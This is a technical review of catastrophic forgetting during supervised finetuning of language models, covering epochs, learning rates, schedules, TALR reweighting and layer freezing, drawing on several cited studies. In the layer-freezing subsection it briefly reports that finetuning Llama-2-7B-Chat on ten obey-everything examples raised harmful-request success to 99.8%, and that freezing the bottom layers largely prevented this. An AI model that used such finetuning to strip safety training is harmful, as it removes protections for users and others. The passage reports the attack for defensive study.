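It is less clear that repetition contributes to forgetting. IFEval accuracy fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by 15 points on average. Each score came from only 50 prompts, giving it a standard error of up to 7 points, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single drop. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that more examples and fewer repeats would have kept more of the model's instruction-following. But the four-epoch runs used the same data as the one-epoch runs, so they also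 took four times as many steps. Separating the effect of repetition from that of extra steps would require IFEval scores for runs of equal length, such as two epochs over 5,000 examples and one over 10,000, which O'Neill and colleagues don't report.

The number of steps doesn't fully explain forgetting either. In one eight-epoch test by O'Neill and colleagues, IFEval accuracy ended much lower with a constant learning rate than with cosine decay, although both runs took the same number of steps. Joshi and colleagues, who mostly trained for two epochs, found that taking more steps by using smaller batches did not increase forgetting. They also found that three epochs were only marginally better than two at the same learning rate.

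### What the extra epochs gain

In the experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, someone choosing the number of epochs by validation loss would stop at about two. The scores on the customers' own evaluations give less reason to stop, but they describe these scores inconsistently. They report in their detailed results that the score "holds or rises" through eight epochs and that the eight-epoch model matches or beats the two-epoch model, but write in their introduction and conclusion that the score "does not improve" past two epochs.

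Both descriptions could be roughly true if the score was flat on average and rose in some cases. In the follow-up with more data, some scores peaked at four epochs, but each score came from only 50 test examples, so the follow-up doesn't resolve this. The extra epochs do not seem to have harmed performance on the target task and may sometimes have helped, so the main argument against them is that they cause forgetting.

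These evaluations may also be biased toward long training. Every training response had already passed the same evaluation, so a model that imitates those responses closely should score well.

Validation loss can rise even when a model's answers are good, because the loss depends on the probability of one exact wording. As the model memorises its training responses, it becomes more confident about what comes next. When a held-out response uses different words, the model gives them a very low probability and the loss rises sharply, even if the model's own answer would be just as good.

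OpenAI faced the same conflict when it built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, finetuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. The model overfit on validation loss after one epoch, but they trained for 16 epochs with cosine decay because more epochs improved human preference ratings. More epochs also improved scores from a reward model (a model trained to predict which response people will prefer), and they used those scores to select the final SFT model.

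This is a precedent for ignoring the validation loss, but not for ignoring forgetting, because GPT-3 was a base model and had no earlier alignment training for SFT to damage. Finetuning an aligned model for 16 epochs could damage its alignment.

When overfitting begins also varies between setups. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could train for up to 64 epochs on the target data before overfitting, so the two-epoch minimum that O'Neill and colleagues found is not a general limit.

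### Forgetting within a single epoch

A single epoch can cause a lot of forgetting. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B chat, an aligned model, without repeating any example. Each run used LoRA for 260 steps of 32 examples. One dataset, OpenOrca, contained instructions with responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other came from news articles newer than the model.

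Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how badly the finetuned model predicted the tokens that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text. This measure can reveal changes that an accuracy score doesn't show. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, the model's accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice reasoning test, fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. But it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of the questions, so it had lost some correct answers and gained others.

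Forgetting turned out to be close to a linear function of the finetuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\approx s-c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{finetune}}$$

The slope $c$ was about 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, so each 0.1 reduction in finetuning loss came with a rise of about 0.17 and 0.11, respectively, in the forgetting measure. The linear fit explained about 95% of the variation in forgetting for OpenOrca and 97% for the news articles, across LoRA adapters of very different sizes.

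Kalajdzievski also fitted a formula for how forgetting grows with the number of trainable weights $P$ and the number of steps $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(P,N)\approx s'-c'\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

All letters except $P$ and $N$ are positive constants that depend on the dataset. As $N$ grows, the term in brackets shrinks and forgetting rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. The data behind the formula stop at 260 steps, so the formula is a weak guide to runs of several thousand steps.

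Kalajdzievski concludes that early stopping can't avoid forgetting, because a run that stops at a given finetuning loss has forgotten about as much as any other run that reaches that loss. On this account, training for fewer epochs reduces forgetting only by reducing learning.

This may not hold in general, for two reasons. First, Kalajdzievski varied the adapter size and the number of steps but not the learning rate, and Rofin and colleagues found that among models with the same training loss, those trained at a higher rate had forgotten more. Second, Kalajdzievski deliberately analyzed only training before overfitting. Once a run repeats its data, the validation loss can rise while forgetting continues. In O'Neill and colleagues' support example, the model lost 39 points on IFEval between two and eight epochs while its validation loss rose.

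Stopping finetuning before validation loss reaches its minimum limits forgetting, but the model also learns less about the target task. Stopping after the minimum prevents further forgetting without giving up any improvement in validation loss, though more training may still have improved the quality of the answers.

### More epochs on fewer examples

In pretraining, new data is better than repeated data when the total amount of training is fixed. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compared the two for language models of several sizes. Compared with one pass over fresh data, repetition raised the loss by less than 2% with up to four epochs and by 10% to 50% with 16 epochs.

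Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite when they finetuned base models on long chains of thought, which are responses that contain step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The examples came from the data used to train Olmo 3, an open language model, and covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general conversation.

They finetuned Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on between 200 and 51,200 examples. The batch size was one, so the number of update steps was the number of examples times the number of epochs. Every run had its own warmup and cosine schedule. They chose each model's learning rate by its results after one epoch on 51,200 examples, so any bias should favour the single-epoch runs.

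The table shows average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every run took 51,200 steps.

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
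| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9% | 34.4% | 18.7% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. Its accuracy stopped improving at around 16 epochs, once it had almost completely memorised the training responses. The Qwen models peaked and then got worse, and the smaller one peaked sooner.

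Much of this gain came from learning to finish. A model that keeps reasoning until it reaches the length limit never gives an answer, so it scores zero on that question. Averaged over the three tests, Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses after the single-epoch run and 89% after 32 epochs. A separate evaluation on GPQA shows how much this matters:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Responses that finished | Correct, out of all | Correct, out of those that finished |
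|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy tripled overall but hardly changed among the responses that finished. This might hide some improvement in reasoning, since the single-epoch model probably finished more often on easier questions. Still, repetition seems to have mainly taught the model the form of a complete response. In another experiment, examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as examples with correct ones, which also suggests that the model learned little new science or mathematics.

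Kopiczko and colleagues measured forgetting by testing Olmo3-7B on MMLU. They compared training for many epochs on 200 examples with training for one epoch on larger and larger datasets, using the same number of steps. Both lowered MMLU accuracy, but repeating the 200 examples lowered it less.

This is good evidence that repetition doesn't always add to forgetting. The results don't explain why it reduced forgetting, but one possible reason is that memorised examples have a loss close to zero and no longer push the weights in a consistent direction, while new examples keep pushing them in new directions.

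The result is hard to apply to an aligned model, though, because a base model has few refusals and little instruction-following ability to lose. MMLU can also miss the kind of forgetting that IFEval detects. And the training data covered many subjects, while finetuning for a target task usually covers one. O'Neill and colleagues measured something closer to the practical concern, but didn't report it at a fixed number of steps.

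### Forgetting in the next round of finetuning

Repetition may have a cost that only appears later. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base to reason, using LoRA and the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. All the copies took 140 steps with 32 examples per step, so each processed 4,480 examples in total:

- One copy repeated 579 solutions about eight times each.
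- Another saw 4,480 solutions to different problems, once each.
- A third returned to the same 579 problems about eight times, but with a new solution each time.

All three solved about 95% of the test problems afterwards. Sheikh then continued training the same LoRA adapters on data unrelated to mathematics. One version was an ordinary epoch of 8,544 everyday instructions. The two harsher versions took only 20 steps but at three times the learning rate, either on the same kind of instructions or on puzzles with answers but no reasoning.

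| First round of training | Before the second round | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 harsh steps on instructions | After 20 harsh steps on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 different solutions | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Only the model trained repeatedly on the same texts lost its ability. Repeating problems did no harm as long as the solutions were new. The number of passes also mattered. Checkpoints taken after one and three passes lost at most about three points, even on the harsh tests, although they had also trained for fewer steps. But in two other models, the three-pass checkpoint already lost accuracy on one of the harsh tests.

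This effect had the same direction in all of Sheikh's repeats on mathematics, but its size varied widely. In the harsh test on instructions, the extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points with Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Five steps of further reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, which resembles the quick recovery of suppressed abilities that Luo and colleagues found.

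Sheikh's explanation has to do with how LoRA works. The adapter adds a product of two small matrices, $BA$, to each weight matrix it adapts. If later training changes them by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$, the product changes by

$$\Delta B\,A+B\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,\Delta A$$

so the same update has a bigger effect when $A$ and $B$ are already large. Repetition made them larger, and later updates moved the weights 1.6 times as far as they did in the model that had seen each solution once. This fits the measurements, but Sheikh didn't test whether it is the cause.

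It does fit what happened when Sheikh merged the adapter into the model's weights and started a new adapter. The model then lost nothing in the ordinary epoch of instructions. But in the harsh test on instructions it still lost 9.4 points more than the model that had seen different solutions, so the merged weights seem to be somewhat fragile as well.

Sheikh's main experiments concern an ability the model already had. When Sheikh taught a model a new artificial skill, repetition mainly made it learn less, and the copy trained on fresh solutions forgot the most in the next round. The evidence that repetition makes a skill fragile is therefore strongest where finetuning draws out existing abilities. This evidence is a reason to avoid many epochs if the same adapter will be finetuned again, even when tests show no harm after the first round.

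### Epoch counts in published recipes

Few developers train for exactly one epoch when they turn a base model into an assistant. Kopiczko and colleagues list several projects that used more. *Olmo 3* (2025) used two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and DeepSeek-R1 used two to three. The s1 and LIMO projects, which taught reasoning with small, carefully selected datasets, used 5 and 15 epochs respectively.

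Recipes from 2026 cover a similar range:

- *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) has two epochs for both of its SFT runs, one on 2.9 million reasoning examples and the other on 2.2 million instruction examples.
- *Typhoon-S* (2026) has two epochs with a cosine schedule.
- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) has three epochs, with cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate.
- *EngGPT2* (2026) has five epochs, also with cosine decay to 10% of the peak.
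- *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) varies the number with the size of the dataset. Its finetuning runs on Qwen3-32B have seven epochs for about 3,000 or 10,000 examples, and five for about 32,000 or 100,000. Its 8B runs have seven epochs at every size.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the length of SFT in tokens instead of epochs. Its largest model trained on 280 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and then on 50 billion more while the rate fell.

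Small datasets tend to get more passes, which partly evens out the number of update steps. But these numbers are weak evidence about forgetting. As Kopiczko and colleagues point out, developers usually report the number of epochs without testing alternatives. Most of these runs also teach broad assistant behaviour to a model that doesn't have it yet. Using a five-epoch recipe designed for a base model could do more damage when finetuning a finished assistant on a single narrow task.

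### What a one-epoch limit controls

With a one-epoch limit, the model sees each example only once, which prevents overfitting from repetition unless the dataset contains many near-duplicates. The limit also ties the length of the run to the size of the dataset, so it keeps training short on a small dataset but barely restricts it on a large one. The table shows this for batch size 16 and cosine decay to zero.

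| Run | Update steps | Sum of learning rates, in multiples of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch over 500 examples | 32 | about 16 |
| One epoch over 5,000 examples | 313 | about 157 |
| Eight epochs over 5,000 examples | 2,500 | about 1,250 |
| One epoch over 100,000 examples | 6,250 | about 3,125 |

One epoch over 100,000 examples takes 2.5 times as many steps as eight epochs over 5,000. The single-epoch run could easily cause more forgetting if forgetting depends mainly on the number and size of the steps, but the eight-epoch run would cause more if it depends mainly on repetition. One epoch over 500 examples may be too short to teach the task. If the dataset is very large, training for one epoch on part of it shortens the run and still avoids repeating examples.

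An experiment could finetune one copy of an aligned model for eight epochs on 5,000 examples and another copy for one epoch on 40,000. Comparing the two would show how much repetition itself affects forgetting, as long as the tests include written answers and refusals as well as multiple-choice questions.

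## How a smaller learning rate affects forgetting

When the data and number of epochs are fixed, lowering the peak learning rate usually reduces forgetting a lot and reduces performance on the target task only a little. In one set of finetuning runs on medical calculations, models averaged 69% on general tests after training at the lower of two rates and 38% after training at five times that rate. At the lower rate, they scored about 2 points lower on the calculations. What counts as a small rate depends on the model, the data, the optimizer, the length of the run and whether the run uses LoRA.

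### Medical calculations and shopping queries

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, suspected that earlier studies had found severe forgetting partly because they used high learning rates, such as 0.000005 or 0.00002. They finetuned Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights on two main datasets:

- **MedCalc** has 10,100 training examples. Each gives a short patient note and asks for something like the patient's stroke-risk score, and the example response works through the calculation.
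- **ESCI** has pairs of a shopping query and a product. The model has to decide whether the product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. One version has 49,000 examples with only the label as the response, and another has 34,176 examples in which a larger Qwen model also wrote out the reasoning.

The learning rate was the only setting that varied. Every run used 20 epochs, a batch size of 16, AdamW and cosine decay. Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best target-task score. They measured general capabilities by the average score on IFEval, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming problems), leaving out any test on which the original model scored below 50%.

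On MedCalc, the results at two learning rates were:

| Model | MedCalc at 0.000001 | MedCalc at 0.000005 | General tests at 0.000001 | General tests at 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 54.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9% | 55.1% | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| Average | 53.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 38.1% |

The MedCalc test has about 1,050 questions, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two runs could be due to chance. The 5-point gap for Qwen2.5-3B is probably a real loss caused by the lower learning rate, but that model's gain in general ability was more than five times as large.

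Lower rates also gave the better balance on ESCI when the responses included reasoning. When the responses were only labels, a learning rate of 0.000005 did about as well as 0.000001. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate still caused noticeable forgetting in some of their experiments and fell clearly short on the target task in others. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that higher rates could improve Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the new task but substantially reduced its earlier abilities.

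The size of the effect again depends on the tests. The rate of 0.000005 did much less damage when Lin and colleagues measured general capabilities with MMLU and four other multiple-choice tests. They suggest that the ability to choose an option is easier to preserve than the ability to write a long answer.

At a learning rate of 0.000001, Gemma3-4B reached its best MedCalc score only around epoch 12, so these results don't show that this rate is enough for a single epoch. One epoch over MedCalc takes 631 steps, and at such a low rate the model might learn much less of the task.

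### Why smaller steps should cost less

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that treats a language model as a compressor. The more probability a model assigns to a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text. In these terms, a model learns when its code for the finetuning data gets shorter and forgets when its code for general text gets longer.

They approximate each update as a partial move from the model's current predictions towards the finetuning data:

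$$q_{\text{new}}(a)\propto q(a)^{1-\lambda}\,p(a)^{\lambda}$$

The model gives token $a$ probability $q(a)$, and that token comes next in the data with frequency $p(a)$. The step size $\lambda$ is how far a training step moves $q(a)$ toward $p(a)$. With $\lambda=0$ the model doesn't change, and with $\lambda=1$ its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A lower learning rate gives a smaller $\lambda$.

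Over a whole run, the increase in code length on general text has an upper bound of the form

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}}\le A\sum_t\lambda_t+C\sum_t\lambda_t^2$$

where $A$ and $C$ are constants. Replacing one step with ten steps a tenth the size keeps the first sum the same and cuts the second to a tenth. Progress on the target task depends mainly on the first sum, so the ten small steps teach about as much with a lower bound on the damage.

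For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the target task, the bound becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{general}}\le k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

The second term approaches zero as the steps get smaller, but $k_1\Delta$ remains. This is consistent with the finding that low learning rates reduce forgetting but don't always eliminate it, and with experiments by Rofin and colleagues in which higher learning rates caused more feature drift at equal loss.

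The bound is weaker evidence than those experiments, because actual forgetting could be far below it at every learning rate and the formula for each update only approximates SFT. Lin and colleagues also point out that their theory doesn't determine which rate to choose.

### Easy tokens and hard tokens

The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend mostly on hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability before it learns them. Lin and colleagues examined every token in the MedCalc training responses and found that most were easy. The median probability was close to 1 in all six models they checked, even though the models did badly on MedCalc. Hard tokens tended to come early in a response or at specialist facts, such as a conversion factor between drug doses.

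A low learning rate can teach the task partly because the model already predicts most of each response, so only a small part of its behaviour has to change. When Lin and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-3B, the share of tokens with a probability below 5% fell sharply in the first epoch and was close to zero by the second.

Hard tokens also have a disproportionate effect on the weights. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient raises the model's score for it with a strength of $1-p$. This strength is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01, but only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99.

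In the theory, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of hard tokens per example. A dataset with a quarter as many hard tokens per example therefore allows steps twice as large. Lin and colleagues use this to explain why the label-only version of ESCI, whose responses are very short, tolerated a higher learning rate.

### Giving hard tokens less weight

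Lin and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR). It multiplies each token's loss by a weight that is smaller for harder tokens. To derive the weights, they minimize

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\tau\sum_i w_i\log w_i$$

where $\ell_i=-\log p_i$ is the loss on token $i$, and the weights $w_i$ must be positive and sum to 1. The first term favours easy tokens, and the second keeps the weight from concentrating on just a few of them. The solution is proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$, and TALR simply uses

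$$w_i=p_i^{1/\tau}$$

A token with probability 0.1 counts for a tenth of its normal loss with $\tau=1$ and about a third with $\tau=2$. TALR recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token gains weight as the model learns it. No weight can fall below 0.01, so even the hardest tokens still contribute to the loss.

TALR also resets $\tau$ for each batch, to the median of the examples' average losses. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never scored above 21.7% on MedCalc at the higher learning rate, compared with 58.3% when $\tau$ was reset. Lin and colleagues say that the fixed value made the weights on hard tokens too small. This may not be the whole explanation, because most tokens are easy, so the average losses, and therefore the adaptive $\tau$, were probably below 1 for much of training. A $\tau$ below 1 makes those weights even smaller.

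The table compares TALR with ordinary SFT, LoRA and three other methods. L2 regularization penalizes distance from the original weights. Wise-FT averages the original and finetuned weights. FLOW gives less weight to whole examples that are hard for the model, and sets these example weights once, before training. The results are averages over the same three models, at a low learning rate of 0.000001 and a high one of 0.000005.

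| Method | MedCalc, low rate | General tests, low rate | MedCalc, high rate | General tests, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| L2 regularization | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| Wise-FT | 19.8% | 72.7% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| FLOW | 46.9% | 69.2% | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| TALR | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 48.3% |

No method removed the trade-off completely, but lowering the learning rate was more effective than reweighting the tokens. At the high rate, TALR raised the general score by 12 points and lowered the MedCalc score by less than 2. Ordinary SFT at the low rate scored 19 points higher than TALR at the high rate on the general tests and only about 1 point lower on MedCalc.

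At the low rate, TALR gained 2.5 points on the general tests and lost 3.3 on MedCalc. The trade-off was worse for Qwen3-4B, which gained 0.4 points and lost 6. TALR looks most useful when a task needs a higher rate. The comparison covers only MedCalc because Lin and colleagues lost access to the computing resources needed to test more datasets.

### One epoch of mathematics or code

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two learning rates in one-epoch runs, so repeated examples can't explain any difference in forgetting. They finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an aligned model, on either the 395,000 mathematics examples of MetaMathQA or about 110,000 programming examples. They used a batch size of 128 and a cosine schedule that reduced the learning rate to a tenth of its peak.

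The general score below is the average of five tests, including MMLU. The last column adds up the learning rates over all steps.

| Run | Target task | General tests | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | GSM8K 79.0%, HumanEval 59.2% | 68.9% | 0 |
| Mathematics, peak 0.00002 | GSM8K 73.9% | 22.7% | 0.034 |
| Mathematics, peak 0.000005 | GSM8K 80.3% | 64.2% | 0.008 |
| Code, peak 0.00002 | HumanEval 60.4% | 68.7% | 0.009 |
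| Code, peak 0.000005 | HumanEval 62.2% | 71.5% | 0.002 |

On mathematics, the higher learning rate was worse on both measures. The model lost 46 points of general ability and also got worse at GSM8K.

Much of the collapse probably happened because the model stopped answering in a form that the evaluation could recognise, rather than because it lost knowledge. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84.3% to 8.8%, although guessing would get about half of them right. MMLU accuracy fell less, from 68.3% to 54.3%.

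The improvement in average accuracy after training on code came from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. At the lower learning rate, accuracy on that test rose from 52.9% to 66.5%, while the average of the other four tests hardly changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%. At the higher rate, the average of those four fell to 71.2%, so training on code did cause a little forgetting, but the gain in reasoning hid it in the overall average.

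The dataset clearly matters, but these runs don't show how much of the difference comes from its content, because one epoch took about 3,090 steps on mathematics and only 860 on code. When the learning rate is summed over all steps, the mathematics run at the lower rate and the code run at the higher rate have similar totals, and their general scores are much closer together than those of the two runs at the higher rate. In the MedCalc experiments of Lin and colleagues, the total is about 0.006 at the low rate and 0.032 at the high rate, and general ability again collapsed at the high rate. These are only a few runs with different models and tests, but they suggest that a learning rate is hard to judge without knowing the length of the run.

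The starting model also made a large difference. Zheng and colleagues finetuned two other aligned models on the same mathematics data, using only the lower learning rate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's general score rose from 72.2% to 72.6%, while Ministral-8B-Instruct's fell from 72.0% to 57.4%. After training on code, both models scored slightly higher than before.

### Forgetting that a small rate does not prevent

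A small learning rate doesn't always prevent forgetting. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. They then did the same with questions about 20,000 other invented people, starting at a learning rate of 0.000005. Within 150 steps, the model's accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The learning rates over those steps add up to less than 0.001, well below the total for any run in the table above.

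To check whether the model had lost the knowledge, Zheng and colleagues retrained checkpoints on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. The model still stored the facts but no longer used them to answer the old questions. They call this spurious forgetting, and it resembles the fast suppression that Luo and colleagues found in their artificial language.

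The early steps mostly reversed what the model had learned about answering the original questions, and changes in the layers nearest the input contributed heavily to this. A change there affects the output of every later layer, where further changes can add to it. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze the bottom layers, including the input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), and trained only the rest. This raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data worked better, with accuracy reaching 77%.

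Freezing just the bottom layer added to the benefit of a low learning rate. In the one-epoch mathematics runs at the lower rate, it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's general score from 64.2% to 66.1% and Ministral's from 57.4% to 64.0%, with no noticeable loss of mathematical ability in either model.

Freezing more layers can help when the new data resembles what the model already does. Finetuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every instruction raised the success rate of harmful requests to 99.8%. With the bottom six layers frozen, the rate was 1.2%. But when the new data contained many new facts, freezing that many layers made the model worse at learning and remembering them.

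### Batch size and learning rate

In pretraining, the usual rule is to raise the learning rate along with the batch size. For SFT, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) instead recommend large batches with low learning rates in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*. They finetuned four base models with 3 to 7 billion weights on broad instruction data, using batch sizes of 128, 3,840 and 7,680 and peak rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. Large batches with lower rates gave better results on MMLU, a test of conversation and a collection of harder benchmarks.

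When the number of epochs is fixed, a smaller learning rate and a larger batch size both make training gentler. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, so doing this and halving the learning rate cuts the sum of the learning rates over all steps to a quarter. Larger batches also make each gradient less noisy, which should slow the random drift that Luo and colleagues describe.

Pareja and colleagues also noticed that the better runs had smaller gradients and higher training loss early on, so a low early loss was a poor reason to prefer a higher learning rate. But they compared final benchmark scores of base models and didn't measure what an aligned model forgets.

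Their batch sizes don't suit narrow finetuning either. One of their datasets has 308,343 examples, so an epoch at batch size 3,840 takes 80 steps. With 5,000 examples, an epoch would take two steps, the second with a partly filled batch.

The best learning rate seems to depend only weakly on batch size at ordinary batch sizes. When O'Neill and colleagues tried batch sizes from 8 to 64 for LoRA, the best rate rose by about 17% with each doubling for the smaller Qwen models and didn't rise for the Llama models. Joshi and colleagues found that smaller batches didn't increase forgetting, so reducing the learning rate is a more reliable way to limit forgetting than increasing the batch size.

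### What counts as a small learning rate

What counts as a small learning rate depends most on the finetuning method. O'Neill and colleagues swept learning rates for nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, training each for one epoch on 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest at a rate of about 0.001 for LoRA at every size and about 0.00003 for full finetuning. In matched runs, the best rate for LoRA was typically about 33 times the best rate for full finetuning. A rate of 0.0001 is therefore low for LoRA but more than three times the best rate for full finetuning.

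LoRA needs higher learning rates partly because one of its two small matrices normally starts at zero, so the first steps change their product very little. A scaling factor also multiplies the product, so two LoRA runs with the same learning rate can still change the model by different amounts.

This probably explains LoRA's poor results in the comparison by Lin and colleagues. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a thousandth of the best LoRA rate in the sweep by O'Neill and colleagues, the LoRA models scored only 18.1% on MedCalc. They had hardly learned the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about how LoRA performs at a suitable rate. The low general average comes mostly from Gemma3-4B, which scored exactly 12.41% at both learning rates. That looks more like a fault in the runs or the evaluation than forgetting.

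The best learning rate also depends on the optimizer. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate for Muon, a newer optimizer, was about a third of AdamW's.

Model size matters mainly near the upper limit of the learning rate. LoRA at a learning rate of 0.003 was unstable for many of the larger models, and Llama-3.1-8B often ended with a higher validation loss than it had before finetuning. For full finetuning, the best learning rate was higher for datasets with longer responses, and about twice as high for the longest as for the shortest.

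The best full-finetuning rate in this sweep is 30 times the low rate that Lin and colleagues recommend for MedCalc, partly because O'Neill and colleagues chose rates without regard to forgetting. The sweep's runs were also much shorter. At batch size 16, they took 313 steps, while 20 epochs of MedCalc take about 12,600. The learning rates summed over all steps are close, at about 0.005 for the sweep and 0.006 for MedCalc.

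A learning rate can also be too low. When Lin and colleagues finetuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on MetaMathQA for two epochs, a rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance between learning mathematics and limiting forgetting. At 0.0000005, the model improved less at mathematics.

It makes sense to define a small learning rate relative to the best rate for the same model, data, method, optimizer and number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues found that several rates often give nearly the same validation loss. The lowest of these rates is then the natural choice for limiting forgetting, as long as the model still does well on the target task.

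## Cosine decay and other learning-rate schedules

It is not yet clear whether decay itself protects general capabilities or only makes the average step smaller. In the most direct test so far, a model kept much more of its instruction-following ability with cosine decay than with a constant rate, but the learning rates in the constant-rate run also added up to twice as much. A method called FINCH starts with small steps and enlarges them, the opposite of cosine decay, and it caused far less forgetting than ordinary cosine runs.

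### A constant rate against cosine decay

O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules in two experiments. In the first, they finetuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000 examples from either the security or the leasing task. They used three batch sizes and four peak learning rates, so the two tasks together gave six comparisons at each rate.

| Peak rate | Schedule with the lower validation loss | Average difference |
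|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Constant, in all six comparisons | 0.0175 |
| 0.0003 | Constant on average, but not in every comparison | 0.0019 |
| 0.001 | Cosine, in all six comparisons | 0.0448 |
| 0.003 | Cosine | 2.03 (at the end of training) |

The best LoRA rate in O'Neill and colleagues' earlier sweep was 0.001, so a constant rate helped only when the peak was too low. This would be expected if only the sum of the learning rates mattered. A constant rate gives twice the sum of cosine decay with the same peak, which helps a run that has learned too little and hurts one that was already well tuned. The comparison at 0.001 also favours cosine decay, because they found that rate using cosine runs. A constant rate of 0.0005 would be a fairer comparison, but they did not test it.

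The results at 0.003 are harder to explain by the sum alone. The constant-rate runs ended with a validation loss 1.7 to 5.0 above their own best checkpoints, so they improved at first and then became unstable. Decay makes this less likely because the rate soon falls below the unstable range.

The first experiment measured only validation loss, while the second also measured forgetting but consists of a single run. O'Neill and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs at a constant rate and compared the result with the cosine run of the same length. Validation loss was almost the same, at 0.13 with the constant rate and 0.14 with decay. IFEval accuracy was 15% with the constant rate and 39% with decay. The untuned model scored 78%.

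The 24-point gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts, since it would be almost three standard errors even with only 50 prompts. But a second pair of runs with different random seeds could give a different gap.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that decay "recovers much of the erosion", which would mean the model lost the ability at high learning rates and regained it as the rate fell. It may instead have lost less of the ability, because its learning rates added up to half as much. IFEval scores from just before the decay and at the end would help distinguish these two explanations.

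The similar validation losses also don't mean that the two models learned the task equally well. Both had trained far past the point of lowest validation loss, and the constant-rate model scored lower on the customer's own evaluation. In this comparison, the model trained with decay forgot less and did better on the task.

### Other comparisons in finetuning

Earlier evidence suggests that the schedule makes little difference to the quality of a finetuned base model. Pareja and colleagues finetuned Granite 7B with a peak learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 3,840. The best MMLU accuracy was 52.4% with a constant rate and 52.5% with cosine decay. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, the constant rate did slightly better, at 6.76 against 6.68.

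They ran each setting with only one random seed, and such large batches make the gradients less noisy, which may reduce the benefit of decay. The cosine run also reached its best MMLU score after 1.2 million training samples, while the constant-rate run reached its best after 2.5 million. Most importantly, they did not test what an aligned model forgets.

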